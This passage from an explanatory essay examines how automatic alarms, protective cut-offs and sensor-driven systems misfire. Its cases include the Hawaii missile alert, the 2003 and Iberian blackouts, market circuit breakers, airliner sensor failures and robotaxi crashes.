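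Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did when warned, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways that their statistics did not capture. Surveys have given mixed results. Trainor (2015) found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take shelter. Yet residents' estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, and people disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. If residents do not know how often their warnings are wrong, the simple explanation that false alarms erode their trust cannot be quite right. They may be copying neighbours who stay put, or some other feature of these counties may explain both findings.

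The main evidence that people can keep responding to alarms that are often wrong comes from air traffic controllers. Their computers sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together. In a study published in 2009, Christopher Wickens, one of Dixon's co-authors, and several colleagues examined almost 500 of these alerts from five American control centres and found that nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one and no slower to respond. They had often begun to move the aircraft before the alert sounded.

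That last detail probably explains much of the difference. A controller is already watching the aircraft on radar and can check an alert at a glance. A family that hears a siren at night usually cannot see the tornado, and has to decide whether to spend half an hour in a basement or drive to a shelter. Even a true warning covers many more houses than the tornado will hit. By the cost rule, a more troublesome response requires stronger evidence. Controllers also had more reliable alarms, with about half of them true, compared with about a fifth of Birmingham's tornado warnings.

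People are most likely to neglect alarms when false ones are frequent and checking them is slow or impossible. The DEW Line fits this pattern. Its technicians could check a screen, but the alarms were frequent and each check interrupted other work. A professional duty to respond presumably makes neglect less likely, though the DEW Line shows that it is not enough to prevent it.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

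At 8:07 on a Saturday morning, people in Hawaii received a false missile warning on their phones. The message said that a ballistic missile was on its way, that they should take shelter at once, and that this was not a drill. Most of them had no history of false missile warnings to make them sceptical, and an attack seemed possible because North Korea had tested long-range missiles the previous year.

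The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American emergency alerts, traced the error to a drill at the state's emergency management agency. The night supervisor started it without notice as the day shift was taking over, and the day supervisor misunderstood which shift it was for. The night supervisor pretended to call from the US military's Pacific Command and played a recorded message to the officers on duty. The message began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer at the alert computer said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". Others in the room understood that it was an exercise.

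The officer clicked "yes" when the computer displayed a prompt to confirm that he wanted to send the alert. Such a prompt can catch an accidental click, but it does not help when the officer is acting on a mistaken belief, because it gives him no new evidence about the missile.

Pacific Command confirmed within about three minutes that nobody had launched a missile. The agency soon stopped the alert from going to more phones, but it had no prepared message for retracting a false alert. Staff posted a correction on social media at 8:20 and sent one to phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning. Unlike NORAD's officers, who had dismissed their false attacks within minutes by checking the sensors, the public had to wait for an official to tell them the alert was false.

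Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later sorted tweets about the alert and found that many of those sent during the 38 minutes before the correction were from people trying to find out whether it was real. After the correction, more of the tweets expressed distrust of the authorities or complained that people had not known what to do.

After the false alert, Hawaii required two people to approve an alert and prepared a cancellation message. Skitka's study of crews gives reason for caution about the two-person rule, since two people who rely on the same source of information tend to share its errors. But a second person would probably have stopped that alert, because the other officers had heard the word "exercise".

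## Automatic cut-offs in power grids and financial markets

The devices that disconnect a faulty power line act within seconds at most, before a person can check the readings, which usually come from one place. Each device protects one piece of equipment by cutting it off. This does little harm while the rest of the grid is working normally, because the power takes another route. But if a disturbance pushes many readings past their limits at once, each disconnection adds to the disturbance and can set off the next. This happened in north-eastern North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Stock exchanges also halt trading automatically, with the added difficulty that traders can see a halt coming.

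### How a relay finds a fault

A protective relay detects electrical faults, such as a short circuit through a tree, and signals circuit breakers to disconnect the line. The commonest kind on transmission lines, the distance relay, measures the voltage V and the current I at its own end of the line and divides one by the other:

**Z = V / I**

The result, Z, is the apparent impedance in ohms. During a short circuit, the wire between the relay and the fault is almost all that limits the current. The wire's impedance is proportional to its length, so Z gives the distance to the fault. If each mile of line has an impedance of 0.6 ohms, a reading of 24 ohms indicates a short circuit 40 miles away. In normal operation, with 200,000 volts driving 1,000 amperes, the same relay would calculate 200 ohms.

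The official report on the 2003 blackout, U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes three zones of protection:

1. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips it immediately.
2. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond. It waits briefly, so that a relay nearer the fault can act first.
3. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end and waits longer. It is a backup in case the protection on the next line fails.

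Zone 3 has to trip at a fairly high impedance to detect faults so far away. A heavy load raises the current and tends to lower the voltage, and both changes reduce the measured impedance. A heavily loaded line can therefore give the same reading as a distant short circuit.

### A silent alarm in Ohio

The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003. It had stalled on one event, and new data piled up behind that event. The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found these measurements by searching through their screens, but they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

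When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to the backup. The backup had the same fault within minutes and failed 13 minutes after the main server. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff thought they had solved the problem because diagnostics showed every program running, and nobody checked with the control room.

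Between 15:05 and 15:42, three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines supplying the Cleveland and Akron area touched overgrown trees and tripped. The first was carrying less than 45% of its rated load, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a technical report by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. A neighbouring company had telephoned at 14:32 about an earlier, brief trip, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and denied that there was a problem. They did not accept such reports as real until 15:42. (One operator's log records the alarm failure at 14:14, but the operator may have written the entry later.)

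Relying on an alarm's silence is dangerous because silence means "all clear" only while the alarm works. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn its operators that the alarm system had failed. One remedy is a regular test signal whose absence sets off a separate warning, similar to the messages NORAD continuously sent to check its lines.

### The Sammis–Star trip

The load from the three lost lines shifted to smaller 138 kV lines, 16 of which tripped between 15:39 and 16:09. It also shifted to the 345 kV line between Sammis and Star, the main remaining path into the area. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected that line, although there was no short circuit.

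The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported that the voltage at the Star end of the line was 90.8% of normal and the current was 120% of the line's rating. Apparent impedance is the ratio of voltage to current, so it was about a quarter lower than at full rated load and normal voltage (0.908 / 1.2 = 0.76). The line was also carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. A short-circuited line draws mostly reactive current, so the extra reactive power made the overload look even more like a fault.

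Once the line was out, its load moved to other lines and reduced their apparent impedance too. Zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays set to behave like them, tripped many of the important lines that went out over the next five minutes. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down and tens of millions of people had no power.

Voting logic of the kind used in reactors would not have prevented the Sammis–Star trip, because the relay measured correctly and worked as designed. A better check is to compare the currents at the two ends of a line. When the line is carrying a load, the current that enters at one end leaves at the other, but a short circuit on the line draws current in from both ends. This method needs a communication link between the two ends, but it cannot provide backup for the next line.

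NERC later required relays on important lines not to trip at 150% of the line's rated current with the voltage at 85% of normal. Since 0.85 divided by 1.5 is 0.57, a relay set this way should have held at the 0.76 calculated for Sammis–Star. The overloaded line would still have been heating up, but the operators would have had more time to respond. With this setting, however, zone 3 may no longer cover some distant faults that it used to.

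The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star trip. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and for most of the afternoon its operators did not know that they needed to.

### Too much voltage in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. The voltage was too high, whereas low voltage had helped spread the 2003 blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called the event the first of its kind in Europe. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) summarises the findings of 49 specialists from grid operators and regulators.

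Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so a plant that cut its output or disconnected absorbed less just when the grid needed it to absorb more. Lightly loaded lines also raise the voltage. Around noon, operators had reduced exports and reconnected lines to calm two episodes of oscillation, and these measures had raised the voltage.

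From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and the voltage began to climb. Three groups of disconnections followed.

| Time | What disconnected | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada serving wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

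Each loss raised the voltage further. By 12:33:19 the generators in Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with those in the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

An automatic scheme then cut off customers because frequency was falling, the usual sign of a generation shortage. The scheme worked as it should but could not stop the rise in voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American electricity research institute, points out that such schemes can make high voltage worse, because cutting off customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

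### Which plants left too early?

Most of continental Europe keeps its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, while its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were therefore allowed to disconnect at 435 kV, a voltage the rules sometimes allowed the grid to reach.

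In the Iberian outage, some plants disconnected prematurely. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV, as Modern Power Systems reported from the panel's earlier factual findings. The transformer's protection was measuring its 220 kV side, where the voltage was high enough to trip it. Other plants also measured voltage away from their connection to the grid, and some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. The final report identifies at least ten disconnections that did not comply with the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). But the panel could not establish what caused most of the trips in the second and third groups, so the total number of premature trips is unknown.

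Blame for the blackout is disputed. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said some generators had disconnected before the voltage passed the legal thresholds (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, attributed the blackout to an accumulation of circumstances far beyond what operators normally plan for. EPRI, in a review paid for by the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa, emphasised long-standing weaknesses in voltage control across the system.

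The panel found fault on both sides. Conventional power stations that were supposed to control voltage often absorbed too little reactive power. Operators manually switched on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Correct protection settings would have given the operators more time, but the 435 kV operating limit would still have left little room for error.

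The panel recommended that plants adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, that reactors switch on automatically, and that Spain keep to the 420 kV limit. It also wanted grid operators to examine every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, because a wrong setting may otherwise go unnoticed until many plants trip together.

### Data centres that count to three

Customers' own protective equipment can also disturb a grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The line's breakers disconnected it properly, then tried three times from each end to reconnect it. Breakers normally do this because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the sequence produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a fifteenth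 of a second and pulled the local voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres have batteries that keep their computers running through voltage dips, and many return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But NERC's *Incident Review* found that some switch to backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. In this incident, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, spread over some 60 sites according to Bauer's *Data Center Event* (2025).

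All six voltage dips in this case came from one broken part, so the later dips were much weaker evidence of a failing grid than the rule assumed. Three dips would be good evidence if they had separate causes. A low threshold still suits the owner of a data centre, who loses little by switching to backup power needlessly but might lose thousands of running servers by switching too late. A needless switch mostly harms the grid, where voltage and frequency rise because generators are suddenly producing too much.

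In 2024 both stayed within safe limits. A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts it at about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest of these disconnections came on 22 July 2026, after a wire pulled free of its fitting on another 230 kV line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes how data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. This was the same feedback as in Spain, except that customers were disconnecting instead of power stations. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%, and its operators restored the balance within nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating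 committee, said the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

NERC's standards did not apply to data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for them by 31 December. These will cover connection requirements and the data that grid planners need. They will not set how deep or long a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects, which NERC expects to address in 2027. Until then, owners can largely choose whether their data centres disconnect after three dips.

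### Pausing a market

A sudden fall in share prices is ambiguous because it may reflect bad news or a temporary shortage of buyers. A market circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, which gives people time to find out the cause.

The best evidence that a short pause can help comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010), reconstructs the crash. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the pace of selling by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and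 a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Buyers returned during the pause, though a single case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery.

The pause did not cover individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had systems that automatically stopped trading when prices moved too sharply. Each firm protected itself, much as the Spanish power plants did, and together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares traded for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

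American regulators then introduced halts for single shares. Since 2013 each share has had a band of permitted prices around its recent average, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, these rules triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*. The halts were meant to allow time for better information, but they made information harder to get. With many shares halted or late to open, traders could not tell what the funds that held them were worth, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

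### Do traders race the halt?

Critics argue that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to stop, through what economists call the magnet effect. As prices near the limit that triggers a halt, people who might want to sell later have a reason to sell at once, while they still can.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a major index fell 5% and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. The table compares this rule with market-wide halts in the United States.

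| Date | First halt | Next threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 350 points (about 4.5%) | 550 points (about 7%) | Reached in about 25 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached in about 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached in about 2 minutes |
| US, 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Not reached on any day |

China suspended its rule after the second day, and its securities regulator cited the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show how the effect can arise in a mathematical model. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell earlier, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices on the Taiwan exchange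 rose faster as they neared their daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit.

Other markets provide evidence against the magnet effect, in which prices accelerate toward a limit as they near it. *On the magnet effect of price limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such acceleration on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit starts an auction lasting about five minutes. A seller there has less to fear from a halt than one who may be shut out until the next day. After the four American halts of March 2020, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own mechanism.

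The comparison is difficult because halts occur only on days when prices are already falling fast. Some of the further falls in China after trading resumed might have happened without any rule. Still, the gap of only two percentage points between a short pause and a full day's closure gave sellers an unusually strong reason to hurry. In the United States in March 2020, the next threshold was six points away. Even so, the S&P 500 ended three of the four days with halts below the level that had triggered them, so the pauses did not stop prices from falling further amid bad news about the pandemic.

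### Starting again

Someone has to reverse a trip, and conditions may have changed by then. Repeated attempts to reconnect a faulty line in Virginia caused the voltage dips that led the data centres to disconnect. If their 1,500 MW of demand came back at once, the grid would suddenly be short of power, so NERC advises operators to agree in advance on how quickly large customers may reconnect.

Restarting an entire grid is harder. After the Iberian blackout, several attempts to restart small areas within Spain separately failed, and operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring ones. Uncontrolled solar output made it hard to balance supply and demand in a small area. The collapse took about a minute and a half, but Spain's transmission network was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day, more than 15 hours later.

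Software can accumulate a backlog while it is stopped. At OpenAI (2026), a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to AI models. Other automatic systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information about which machines were doing what. When the breaker was released on 4 March 2026, all the queued changes ran at once and took out of service many of the programs that answer users' requests. Errors and delays lasted about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the capacity by hand.

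Stock exchanges also collect orders during a halt, but they can reopen with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at one price, and traders can cancel old orders beforehand. After August 2015, American exchanges agreed to extend a halt and widen the range of permitted prices if an auction could not match enough buyers and sellers. OpenAI planned safeguards to stop queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause. Smaller batches would limit the immediate damage, but outdated changes would still be wrong, so the company also planned to make its systems better at detecting when their information about the machines was out of date.

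## Aircraft and cars that act on false or doubtful readings

When an aircraft's sensors disagree in flight, it has only its remaining instruments and its pilots to fall back on. The flight computers have to pick a value, keep using an old one or hand control to the crew. A driverless car can also stop. Each of these responses went wrong at least once between 2008 and 2025.

### A gap in the filter

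On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. A false reading indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

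The A330 has three sensors for this angle, called the angle of attack. For most quantities its computers used the median of three readings, which one wrong value cannot shift far. The angle of attack was an exception, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, with these checks:

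1. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3.

This handled a single spike or a lasting fault, but it failed if a second short spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Airbus reproduced the dive in a simulation with a true angle of 2.3° and a false reading of 50.6°, which average about 26°. Two automatic protections responded together and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10°. The captain's stick had no effect for nearly two seconds. The averaging rule was meant to guard against an error shared by two sensors, but it let through an error from a single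 sensor. The median would have stayed near 2.3°.

After the first dive, a spare computer took over the elevators, but it used the same rule, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later.

The designers had been more careful about low altitude. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds. The computers would have rejected the source of a false reading that lasted longer than one second, so spikes of this kind could not cause a dive near the ground.

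The ATSB found no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate low enough to meet the certification rules for an event this severe. The faulty data unit had probably labelled one quantity's value as another's, but the investigators could not establish why. Airbus changed how the aircraft processes angle-of-attack readings, which protects it whatever causes the spikes.

### A warning that stopped in the stall

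The Qantas crew also heard repeated stall and overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was not close to either condition. The captain's speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain relied on those to fly and correctly treated the warnings as false. Less than eight months later, the pilots of another A330 did not act on a genuine stall warning.

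Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the measured speeds then disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to "alternate law", a mode without automatic protection against a stall. The pilot's control inputs then destabilised the flight path. The aircraft hit the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

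Disconnecting when the readings disagreed was defensible, because ice can block several probes at once and make the majority wrong. But the pilots had no better measure of speed than the computers did. The procedure for this situation is to hold a known pitch and engine power, but BEA found that the pilots never connected the loss of airspeed readings with it. According to Flying, they had received no training in handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The aircraft had been in steady flight, and the speed readings recovered within about a minute, so the pilots probably needed to change very little.

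The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew either thought the warnings were false or took the shaking of the airframe for a sign of excessive speed. The warning then stopped while the stall deepened, because the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning came back.

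The stall warning stopped only because the computers had no valid data. When it returned, a pilot could also have wrongly thought that lowering the nose had caused the stall. It is uncertain how much this affected the crew, since they had already failed to respond to almost a minute of uninterrupted warning.

Airbus and Air France already knew about the weakness of the probes, and work to fit new ones began two days before the accident, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. European regulators had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the change.

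Handing control to the pilots helped on the Qantas flight because the captain could compare his display with two others that worked. On the Air France flight, the handover came at night and without warning, and the pilots had to diagnose a fault they had not practised handling.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one at a time. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. If the angle was too high, it automatically turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

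Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 21° too high. A replacement sensor had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept pulling it back up until they lost control. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and the Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says that nobody had told the crew how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned.

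The same aircraft had flown the day before with the same bad sensor. That crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and continued to Jakarta. People could therefore recover from the fault, but this is weak support for relying on them to do so. On 10 March 2019 a false angle reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its crew also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

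MCAS should have required very strong evidence before activating, because a needless activation could crash the aircraft, whereas pilots could fly safely without the system. Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, which can safely be switched off, but the A330's stall protection needed a third sensor so that it could keep working after one had failed. The new MCAS also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

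### One second without braking

A car has less time than an airliner to check a reading. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
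|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
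| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software discarded the record of where she had been whenever it changed its classification of her. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that had not moved, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because the designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

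The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

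After that second, the software calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the one-second delay before braking affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. Braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, compared with about 37 mph if the car had braked equally hard after the delay. But the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit even immediate braking would have left an impact speed of about 35 mph. Removing the delay would have lowered the impact speed only slightly unless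 Uber had also removed the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

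Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as allowed even when a crash was unavoidable. It also left Volvo's braking system on and put a second operator in each car. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's designers had relied on the operator to make up for the suppressed braking, but the company rarely checked its recordings of operators, and she had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

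### How much needless braking regulators accept

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, can treat such braking as a defect. In 2022 it began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking.

NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking set limits on both failing to brake and braking needlessly. It required new cars to avoid specified collisions with vehicles and pedestrians from September 2029. It also included two tests for needless braking, in which a car drives over a steel plate in the road or passes between two parked cars. In both, the system may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Carmakers objected that the collision tests would force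 them to make cars brake earlier and more often than drivers expect.

The rule set no maximum rate of needless braking in ordinary traffic. A car could pass both tests and still brake for shadows or overhead signs, and NHTSA would then have to rely on complaints and its power to order recalls. United Nations Regulation No. 152, which applies in Europe, is similar. It requires manufacturers to design systems that avoid braking when no collision is imminent, and includes tests for a few situations.

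### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Robotaxis have no operator on board, so they need a safe state that they can reach by themselves. The industry calls this a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping at the side of the road. On 2 October 2023, a car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a woman in San Francisco while trying to reach that condition.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic could make sense. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped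 only because her body was making a wheel slip. Otherwise it might have continued for 100 feet.

The car had other evidence. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before losing her, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify them as part of a person. It also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, so the manoeuvre would have achieved little.

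Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that it should have waited for them. Moving after a collision can kill somebody under the car, while waiting blocks a lane for a minute or so. Cruise's earlier cars had been heavily criticised for blocking streets, and Koopman suspects this influenced the design.

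California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. A law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In those briefings, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not point it out.

### Waiting for a person at every dark light

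On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that when they were unsure, they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added this check out of caution when its fleet was small. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and too many cars were left waiting at once.

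Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the same state regulator that the lights began to fail at noon and that its cars coped well for several hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops were unrelated to dark lights.

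This kind of queue can grow quickly once requests exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose 20 people each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If the cars send 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. A check that normally takes seconds can then leave a car standing at an intersection.

Stopping was not a safe state for the rest of the city. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. (The SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops,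 since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.)

Koopman called the stalls an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025). Each request was cautious, but together the requests contained information that no single car had. One dark traffic light could be a broken bulb or a perception error, but hundreds of requests from the same part of a city are strong evidence of a power cut. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith wrote on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

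Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in cars' requests for confirmation. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This removes much of the queue but also many of the human checks, so a mistake in how the software handles dark traffic lights could affect every car in the area.

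## How trained classifiers and people misread ambiguous input

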